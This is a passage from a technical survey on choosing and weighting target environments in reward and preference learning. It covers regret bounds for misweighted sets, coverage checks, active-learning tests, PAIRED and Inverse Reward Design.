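Research on language models has mostly selected from comparisons that already have labels. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a score for how closely the change from training on a comparison matches the change that would improve results on a validation set. It warns that the score can overfit to that set. *ProDS* (2025) builds its validation set from the target task's prompts, with GPT-4 judging the responses, and uses it to select training examples.

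This kind of score can't be used directly to rank unanswered questions. The two possible answers to a comparison produce training steps in opposite directions. If the steps are averaged, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, they cancel exactly, so every unanswered comparison scores zero.

Using several targets also requires a way to combine their scores. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), which covers tasks with checkable answers instead of preferences, ranks training prompts separately for each validation set and then combines the ranks. Ranking discards how much each prompt helps, so a small benefit on one set can count as much as a large benefit on another.

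Developers who can't name a target can instead train for many possible ones. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this by giving more weight, up to a set limit, to the examples in each batch on which the model does worst. They trained on one preference dataset and tested on two others. They report more accurate reward models on average, with a marked improvement on reasoning. But this method can only reweight prompts already in the data, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake in the earlier example if the data lacked the unusual prompt.

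No published study appears to choose comparisons for one assumed distribution of prompts and then measure how regret changes as that assumption becomes less accurate.

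## What does it cost to guess the set wrongly?

A target set can be wrong in three ways. It can omit an environment that the system will encounter, include one that the system will never encounter, or give the right environments the wrong weights. Under the average rule, all three are errors in the weights, because omitting an environment gives it a weight of zero and including an impossible one gives it a weight above zero. However, some of these errors do much more harm than others.

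### The three errors in the running example

Suppose the system will act in environment 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and in environment 2 on the other 40 per cent. Question 1 then gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average and question 2 gains 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so a system with only one question should ask question 2. Environment 3, with its high-stakes choice between A and D, never comes up, so question 3 gains nothing. The table shows what happens when the system makes a different assumption about where it will act.

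| Assumed target set | Rule | Question asked | True gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments 1 and 2, weights 0.6 and 0.4 (correct) | average | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Environment 1 only | either | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Environments 1, 2 and 3 | worst case | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Environments 1 and 2, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | average | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Environments 1 and 2, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | average | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

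Leaving out environment 2 halves the gain here, but the loss could be much larger. If C were worth +3,000 or −3,000, asking question 2 would gain 600, and the system would miss nearly all of it. Giving environment 2 even a tiny positive weight prevents this. With an assumed weight of 0.001, question 2 would score 1.5, and the system would ask it.

Including environment 3 wastes the only question under the worst-case rule. But the average rule switches to question 3 only if environment 3's assumed weight is above about 11 per cent, provided environments 1 and 2 keep their true proportions relative to each other.

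Wrong weights matter only when they change which question scores highest. As calculated earlier, question 2 wins as long as environment 2 has a weight above 0.25. If the correct weight is 0.4, a designer who uses 0.3 still picks question 2, but one who uses 0.2 does as badly as if they had left out environment 2 altogether.

### A limit on the loss from wrong weights

For a single question under the average rule, a short argument limits the loss. Write gain(q, e) for the improvement that question q makes in environment e, and suppose it always lies between 0 and M. Let w be the true weights and w′ the assumed ones. The total variation distance between them is

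> TV = ½ Σ |w(e) − w′(e)|, summed over the environments.

The total variation distance between two sets of weights is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no environment in common. If one set gives two environments weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2.

Let q\* be the best question under the true weights and q′ the question the system asks, which is the best under the assumed weights. Write D(e) for gain(q\*, e) − gain(q′, e). The loss is Σ w(e) · D(e). Under the assumed weights, q′ scores at least as well as q\*, so Σ w′(e) · D(e) is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the loss gives a number at least as large as the loss. Since D(e) lies between −M and M,

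> loss ≤ Σ (w(e) − w′(e)) · D(e) ≤ M · Σ |w(e) − w′(e)| = 2M · TV.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose each of two questions gains 1 in its own environment and nothing in the other. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 but the assumed weights are 0.49 and 0.51, the system asks the wrong question and loses 0.2, just under the limit of 0.22.

The limit is usually loose because it allows for a change of ranking that may not happen. In the running example, where M is 1.5, assumed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a limit of 0.3, but the actual loss is zero. If the system's chosen question beats every other by a margin m under the assumed weights, the loss is at most 2M · TV − m, or zero if m is larger than 2M · TV.

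The limit also depends on the most extreme environment, even if the designer gives it the right weight. Suppose environment 3 comes up one time in a million, and the designer knows this but assumes weights of about 0.8 and 0.2 for the other two. M rises from 1.5 to 5, and the limit rises from 0.6 to 2, which is more than any question could gain on average, although the system's choice and its actual loss hardly change.

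Finally, total variation distance doesn't account for how similar environments are. If a designer puts all the weight on a kitchen with white tiles, but the robot will work in an otherwise identical kitchen with blue tiles, the error is as large as possible by this measure even though it does no harm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) gives a bound that accounts for similarity, for a system that looks for the best design while conditions outside its control vary. The bound on the error in a design's expected value depends on how steeply that value changes with the conditions, multiplied by a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of conditions observed.

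The limit is tighter when the set omits an environment. If the remaining environments keep their true proportions, the system asks the best question for them and can lose only in the omitted one. The loss is at most pM, where p is how often that environment comes up and M is the largest improvement possible there. Including an impossible environment with an assumed weight of r causes a loss of at most M · r/(1 − r), where M is instead the largest improvement possible in the system's model of that environment. For environment 3 with an assumed weight of 0.05, this limit is about 0.26. A designer can keep r small, but p depends on where the system is used.

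None of these limits holds under the worst-case rule, which ignores weights.

### More than one question

The proof compares gains under a single belief. After the first answer, a system with the right weights and one with the wrong weights usually have different beliefs, so their later questions have different scores.

Later questions sometimes recover the loss. In the running example, two questions could gain 0.9. A system with the wrong weights asks both as long as both weights are positive, so it has lost nothing by the end, although it does worse if it has to act after the first. The worst-case system asks question 3, then question 2, and ends up 0.3 short, which one more question would recover. The system that left out environment 2 asks question 1, after which every remaining question scores zero. It has no reason to continue, so it never learns about C, however many questions it could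 still ask.

But a small error in the weights can also cause a large loss. Suppose environment 2 offers, instead of C, an option worth f × (1 + 4g), where f and g are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Learning f alone gains 0.5 there, and then learning g gains a further 1.5, but learning g alone gains nothing. If the true weights of environments 1 and 2 are 0.49 and 0.51, a system that scores one question at a time asks about f, then g, and gains 1.02. With assumed weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it asks question 1, then f, and gains only 0.5. A total variation distance of 0.02 between the true and assumed weights therefore causes a loss of 0.52.

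A system that compared whole plans of questions would avoid this. The proof then applies with a plan in place of each question and M as the largest total improvement any plan could make, which gives a limit of 0.08 here. But such planning is rarely practical, as noted earlier.

### Environments where nobody can watch the person

In the running example, the system could have asked about C but saw no reason to. For a system that learns from demonstrations, an environment missing from the set is often also one where it can't observe the person. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to such environments. After n demonstrations, if the warm-up took at most half of them, the regret in any environment e is with high probability at most of the order of

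> d\* · d_U / n + g⊥(e) · W²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on e. As before, d_U is the number of directions that the available environments reveal between them, and d\* measures how noisy the person's runs are. W is the greatest length that the vector of reward weights can have. The new quantity, g⊥(e), is the highest curvature of e in any direction that no available environment reveals. It measures how much behaviour in e depends on what the system cannot learn.

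The proof splits the error in the estimated weights into a part inside the joint identifiable subspace and a part outside it. Demonstrations reduce only the part inside. Its contribution to regret shrinks as n grows, and choosing demonstrations well also helps reduce it. The part outside has a length of at most 2W, because the true and estimated weights each have a length of at most W. Its contribution to regret is roughly its squared length times the curvature, which gives the term g⊥(e) · W². This term doesn't depend on n, and only a different set of environments can lower it.

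Suppose only environment 1 is available and the system will later act in environment 2. The method starts with every weight at zero and discards any update in a direction the environments can't reveal, so C's estimated value stays at zero. If C is worth +3 and the temperature is 1, the system chooses evenly between A and C and loses about 0.86, including the bonus for randomness. But the permanent term is zero in an unseen environment that offers A or two portions of B. Leaving out an environment does no lasting harm if the available ones already reveal everything that matters in it.

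A system can check this before the first demonstration, because the directions an environment reveals don't depend on the person's reward function. It can then quantify the danger with the measure that Lazzati and Metelli use for uninformative feedback. The smallest loss the system could guarantee for environment 2 is 1.5, however long it watched the person in environment 1. Lazzati and Metelli write that if such a figure is too high, one must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Both calculations require someone to have thought of the missing environment.

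The theorem is less useful for predicting the size of the regret, because its multiplier grows exponentially with the sine of the largest angle between the directions that matter in e and those the available environments reveal. With the run length, temperature and reward scale used in the experiments by Villin and colleagues, an angle of a tenth of a degree gives a multiplier with more than 300 digits.

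### A test on 1,000 unseen environments

After the 100 demonstrations in the earlier experiment with ten random environments, Villin and colleagues also measured each method's regret in 1,000 new environments. Each figure is the largest regret in any of the 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
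| Information rule without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information rule with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

GAIL trains a learner until a neural network can't distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. RIME learns a single policy by imitating experts in several environments.

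The two columns are comparable only if the tests were equally hard. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers generated all the test environments by one procedure, independently of the training set, so both columns reflect the same distribution of tests. It is unclear from the appendix whether both columns used the same 1,000 environments. In the training environments, each action always led to the same next state, but in the tests the next state was random, so every test environment was new in that respect too.

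The training set affected regret more than the rule for choosing within it. Regret was more than four times as high in the arbitrarily diverse set as in the uniformly diverse set under the information rule, and more than six times as high under round-robin. Using the information rule instead of round-robin reduced regret by about a third in the arbitrarily diverse set and by less than a tenth in the uniformly diverse set. A version of the information rule that fixed all ten environments' shares in advance, without using any demonstrations, scored 12.64 in the arbitrarily diverse set, practically the same as the best rule in the table.

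Transfer was much worse with the arbitrarily diverse sets, which is surprising because they had much larger second principal angles, and by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee larger angles should help a reward function transfer. The researchers built the sets partly by redirecting moves to the starting state. One possible explanation is that the arbitrarily diverse sets ended up with more of these moves, which would make distant states hard to reach and their rewards hard to learn. The paper doesn't report how many directions each kind of set revealed, or how much of the regret came from directions that no demonstration could reveal, so it's unclear whether more demonstrations would have closed much of the gap.

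Reward-learning experiments have measured only one of the three errors, omission, both here and in Kleine Buening and colleagues' held-out tests. These results give the regret that remained in the omitted environments, but not how much of it the omission caused. Isolating that would require training the same learner with and without the test environments. For a policy-aware score, estimates of the harm from adding an impossible environment or assigning wrong weights rest on derivations like those above, and no published experiment appears to have measured either.

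### Tests from active learning

The closest measurements come from ordinary active learning, where a system chooses which examples a person should label. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) criticises the usual rule, BALD, which scores a label by the information it gives about the model's parameters. In one of its examples, a model has to predict a curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at points farther and farther away. As the distance grows, the information gained about the whole curve increases without limit, but the information gained about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

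Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), needs a target distribution, which describes the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions:

> EPIG(x) = the average, over target inputs x\*, of the information that the label of x gives about the label of x\*.

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea back to work by MacKay in 1992. EPIG resembles a score averaged over a target set, with inputs in place of environments. It isn't policy-aware, because it also counts information that makes a prediction more confident without changing it.

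Bickford Smith and colleagues tested what happens when the target distribution is wrong, using images of handwritten digits. In one test, the model only had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool of unlabelled images contained all ten digits equally often, and any other digit was labelled "neither". EPIG normally drew its target inputs from 1s and 7s. When it drew them from the pool instead, 80 per cent of the assumed weight went to digits that would never occur. In a second test, the model had to recognise all ten digits equally often, but five of them made up only an eleventh of the pool. Using the pool as the target then gave a distribution at a total variation distance of about 0.41 from the correct one.

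In both tests, EPIG still performed strongly with the wrong target. For the test with 1s and 7s, the general limit would be 1.6 times the largest possible improvement, so it rules out nothing. EPIG probably did well because the digits have much in common, so labels that help a model recognise the other digits also help it tell 1s from 7s. In the running example, by contrast, learning about D reveals nothing about B or C. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) supports this explanation, attributing EPIG's advantage partly to a pretrained network that helps the model judge which inputs are similar.

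These tests cover adding an impossible member to the set and giving members the wrong weights, but they measure accuracy rather than regret. They don't test leaving a member out, because the pool always contained every digit the model would need.

A study of models that predict turbulence in plasmas, *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2025), comes closer to testing an omission. It compared pools and applications that covered the same range but with different distributions. A strong mismatch generally reduced performance, though for classifiers the drop was fairly small, and roughly doubling the training examples could make up for it. Pairing a pool that followed a bell curve with an application spread more evenly was catastrophic. Such a pool has few examples near the edges of the range, where an evenly spread application has many.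 The reverse mismatch, with a pool broader than the application, did much less damage. But the pool also determined which examples the system could request, so the result combines the effects of a wrong target and a lack of suitable questions.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) considers a more ordinary case of wrong weights, in which a classifier is trained on a population where one group is rare and then used where that group is common. The aim is to choose which examples to label so that the classifier still works after the change.

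The weights may also depend on what the system is trying to learn. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) studies a case in which the unknown function itself determines where accurate predictions matter. People's values can have a similar effect. Suppose a person who likes C takes the system to environment 2 80 per cent of the time, and a person who dislikes C never does. The average weight is still 0.4, but if the system takes A whenever it is unsure, question 2 now gains 1.2 instead of 0.6. A system that inferred from being in environment 2 that the person likes C would take C without asking, and the question would gain nothing.

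## How can the set be built when deployment is uncertain?

Under the average rule, leaving out an environment can do far more harm than including an unnecessary one with a small weight. Designers who don't know where a system will act should therefore identify the environments where it might act, start with a broad set of them, and give the doubtful ones small weights.

### Sampling from records or a simulator

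The simplest method is to sample environments like those in which the system will work. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) suggests drawing them from records of several million miles of driving, a simulator with adjustable roads, objects and cars, or a learned model that generates new scenes. If every sampled environment gets equal weight, common kinds count more because they appear more often.

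The problem is that a sample can miss many rare kinds of journey. Suppose 90 per cent of a delivery robot's journeys are of common kinds, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 journeys has about a 95 per cent chance of missing any given rare kind. Leaving out one rare kind hardly matters, but the missing kinds together make up about 9.5 per cent of future journeys.

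A designer can estimate this figure without knowing what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size. In the example, about 48 of the 500 journeys would be the only one of their kind, which gives 9.6 per cent. The estimate works because each journey in the sample was equally likely to come last, and the last journey is of a new kind only if its kind appears once in the sample.

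The estimate assumes that the sample and the later journeys come from the same distribution, as Larian and colleagues also assume. He and Dragan advise using a development set large enough to include every scenario the robot will meet, and warn of unanticipated failures otherwise. Summer records, for example, contain no icy roads, and no calculation on those records alone will show that icy roads are missing.

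### Checking coverage before asking anyone

Once a designer has a candidate environment, they can check whether the person's behaviour in the available environments could reveal everything that affects behaviour in the candidate. The check needs no answers from the person because the directions an environment reveals don't depend on the reward function. Villin and colleagues prove this for a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a person takes every action some of the time, whatever they value, so any change in the reward function that makes one available run better relative to another changes how often they choose each.

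So the designer can set all the weights to zero, in which case the person would act uniformly at random. If actions have certain results and runs always start in the same state, the check has three steps:

1. Simulate random actions in each available environment and record the feature totals of each run.
2. Find the directions in which these totals never differ between runs in the same environment. The available environments can't reveal anything about these directions.
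3. Simulate random actions in the candidate. If its runs differ in one of those directions, the available environments don't cover it.

If actions have uncertain results, the designer must first remove the differences due to chance. Otherwise, rain in half the runs would seem to reveal how much the person dislikes rain, even though no action affects the weather.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on how many metres of grass, gravel and brick it crosses. The designer can observe a person choosing routes in a park and a square, but the robot may later work on a campus or in a lane. Each place offers two routes. Observing choices in the park and the square gives no information about the direction (2, 1, 2). For each place, the last column multiplies the differences between the two routes by these numbers and adds up the results.

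| Environment | Routes | Difference (grass, gravel, brick) | Along (2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, available | 10 m grass and 20 m gravel, or 40 m gravel | (10, −20, 0) | 0 |
| Square, available | 20 m gravel, or 10 m brick | (0, 20, −10) | 0 |
| Campus, candidate | 10 m grass, or 10 m brick | (10, 0, −10) | 0 |
| Lane, candidate | 10 m grass, or 10 m gravel | (10, −10, 0) | 10 |

The park and the square cover the campus but not the lane. If the person's true costs for a metre of grass, gravel and brick are 1, 3 and 2, costs of 7, 6 and 8 would produce the same behaviour in the park, the square and the campus. In the lane, a robot with the wrong costs would take the gravel, for a regret of 20. The designer can fix this without observing anyone in the lane, because a place where the person chooses between 10 metres of gravel and 10 metres of brick would also reveal the missing direction.

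This gives a precise meaning to choosing environments for diversity. An environment is worth adding only if it reveals a direction that the others don't and that some candidate needs.

Even if the campus passes the check, the designer may still need to include it in the target set. A policy-aware system that expects to act only in the park and the square can stop asking once it knows the better route in each. It may stop before learning whether the person prefers grass to brick, even though more demonstrations could have shown this. The check also doesn't show how many demonstrations the system would need. That number can be very large if the candidate is only barely covered, which principal angles would indicate. Finally, the check works only for features the designer has listed, so it can't distinguish an icy lane from a dry one if ice isn't on the list.

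### Searching for failures

Designers often discover that an environment is missing from the set when a system fails in it. They write a reward function that works in a few test environments, find one where it produces bad behaviour, revise it and repeat. Assisted Reward Design, a method by He and Dragan, tries to expose these failures earlier by proposing the next environment to test.

The system treats the designer's current reward function as evidence about what they want. It assumes designers are more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour that scores well under their true reward function in the environments they were considering. This gives a probability distribution over possible true reward functions. The system then samples candidate environments and proposes the one where the designer's next reward function should reduce its uncertainty the most. The designer can either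 write a function for the new environment alone or revise the old one to work in all the environments so far.

He and Dragan's stated objective is the highest average reward in deployment, which is the average rule. They use information gain instead because the system doesn't know which environments it will be deployed in. If it knew the true reward function, it could act without regret in any of them. Under information gain, a designer in the running example who had written a reward function for environment 1 would be as likely to see environment 2 next as environment 3, even though the stakes are higher in environment 3.

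The method tends to find failures, although it doesn't search for them directly. An environment is informative when the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to different behaviour there, and the current function is then likely to be wrong. He and Dragan have no proof that this always happens.

The method was tested in a driving simulator where a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward function had six features, such as progress and distance from other cars. With simulated designers and six starting environments, the method led to lower regret than proposing environments at random or proposing the most crowded ones. One revealing environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function caused a crash.

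Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then wrote reward functions over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true reward functions, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of fault in the deployment environments, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Information gain led to the fewest faults on average. Some environments it proposed caused near misses, which were not among the seven kinds of fault, so a search for known faults would have overlooked those environments.

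These results support showing designers environments chosen for what they would reveal. But the study with experts didn't measure regret, and neither experiment tested a regret-based rule. Writing a reward function also takes much more effort than answering a comparison. CRED applies a similar idea to comparisons.

### Cheap episodes and expensive answers

Researchers who train agents with a known reward function also have to choose environments, but they can run far more trials. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which developers leave some features of an environment open, such as the positions of walls, and train a generator to fill them in. Placing walls at random rarely forms a maze, and a generator trained to minimise the agent's reward produces unsolvable mazes.

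Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the generator for the difference between them:

> estimated regret = the second agent's best reward − the first agent's average reward.

If a maze is impossible, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. The generator does best with mazes that only the second agent can solve. Because agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the easiest of these mazes produce the largest difference between the two agents' rewards, so the mazes get harder only as the first agent improves.

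Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for worst-case training and none for random walls. In another maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18 per cent of attempts, and the other two groups never did.

Regret in PAIRED measures a lack of skill, since the agents receive the true reward. In reward learning, an agent can plan perfectly and still have regret because it doesn't know what the person wants. The later regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues measures this kind of regret. They point out that it is impractical to use a generator that improves slowly over thousands of episodes when each episode needs a human demonstration and there may be only a handful of rounds.

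Simulations are easier to run than answers are to collect, so a designer can still use them to choose which environments to collect answers in, as ED-BIRL does. The designer also doesn't need to build every environment in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow each round to search a new subset of environments, so the set can grow as the work goes on.

Such a search varies only the features the developer made adjustable, so a generator that only moves walls will never produce a slippery floor. The search can also find environments that will never occur, so a designer should judge how plausible each one is before adding it to the target set, and weight it by that plausibility.

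### Testing what the system has learned

A designer can also test a finished system in environments outside the set. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, in which every candidate answers the same few questions. The paper calls a policy aligned in an environment if its regret is at most ε from every state.

The test for exact alignment, where ε is zero, applies to a robot assumed to act optimally for some weights w′ on features it shares with the person. Comparing the person's best action in a state with a worse one gives a difference d in feature totals, and the robot passes if w′ · d is above zero for every such comparison. The inequality must be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would be indifferent to everything and might do anything. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test can be short.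 In a grid world with an island, two comparisons were enough to verify any such robot, one checking that it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

The tester can cover several known environments by combining the inequalities from all of them. In the running example, if B and C are worth +1 and +3, the robot only has to prefer B to A and C to A, however many copies of environments 1 and 2 there are. Brown and colleagues propose this extension but leave it to future work.

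They also prove that two test environments are enough to verify alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and dynamics differ. But the tester must know the reward function, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's whole policy. Learning an unknown reward function takes more queries than verifying alignment with a known one.

People who can't write down their reward function have to answer comparisons first, and the tester builds the test from their answers. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests judged every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the person had answered. Answers beyond the first 50 or so added little. A pilot with real human answers produced a test that was right 72 per cent of the time.

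The short test therefore reduces the number of questions put to the robot, which are easy to ask, but not the number of human answers needed to build the test. It is most useful when many robots, or many versions of one robot, take the same test. A new environment can still require new human answers if the existing ones don't determine what the person would want there.

### Acting outside the set

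Even a carefully built set will leave something out, so a system also needs a way to act in unfamiliar environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward function with only dirt, grass and a target in mind. If the robot comes across lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight in, because the designer never gave lava a penalty.

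Inverse Reward Design (IRD) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence only about the environments it was written for, using the model of the designer that He and Dragan later adopted. If the training map has no lava, any penalty for lava would produce the same behaviour there, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before. In the experiments, 5 per cent of the test map was lava, and robots using IRD avoided it far more reliably than robots that took the written function literally. In another version, two sensors whose readings had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for the new cells, and the robot went to a target on which the readings agreed.

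A wide belief over reward functions doesn't by itself make the robot careful, because a robot that maximises average reward ignores how uncertain it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the belief and have the robot take the route whose lowest reward across the samples is highest.

The worst-case rule requires a reference point. Suppose option X is worth 2 under one reward function and −1 under another, and option Y is worth 0 under both. The rule picks Y. Adding 3 to both options under the second function changes no preference, but X is now worth 2 under both functions, and Y is worth 0 and 3, so the rule picks X. The designer therefore has to fix the value of something across the reward functions. If that is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In the experiments, using the robot's typical behaviour in training as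 the reference worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a similar route.

This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In environment 2, suppose the system assigns probability 0.9 to C being worth +3 and 0.1 to it being worth −3. A worst-case planner takes A and gets 0, while a planner that maximises average reward takes C and gets 2.4 on average. If a bad C were worth −300, both would take A. Worst-case planning therefore makes a difference only when the average favours a risk, and it makes sense then only if the designer doesn't trust the probabilities or can't accept the possible loss. Outside the set, the designer has good reason to distrust the probabilities, because they may come entirely from the prior.

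Asking is often better than either approach. A system that learns C's value before it chooses gets 2.7 on average. The answer is worth 2.7 to the worst-case planner but only 0.3 to the other planner, so a cautious system should be willing to ask more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

A system can use the coverage check to decide when to ask. If the available environments cover the new one and the system has already learned what matters there, it can act. It can also act if one policy is best under every reward function not yet ruled out. Otherwise, it should ask if the answer is worth more than the person's time and it can safely wait. A delivery robot can stop at the edge of unfamiliar ground and send a photograph, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop and wait for an answer, so its designer has to decide in advance what it should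 do. Once the person has answered, the designer can add the environment to the target set before the system makes a mistake there. Repeated IRL lets the system make the mistake first.

This works only if the robot recognises that something is new. IRD worked less well in one of the lava experiments, where a classifier labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it. When the classifier labelled a lava cell as the target, the cell looked like the robot's destination, and the robot had no sign that it needed to ask.
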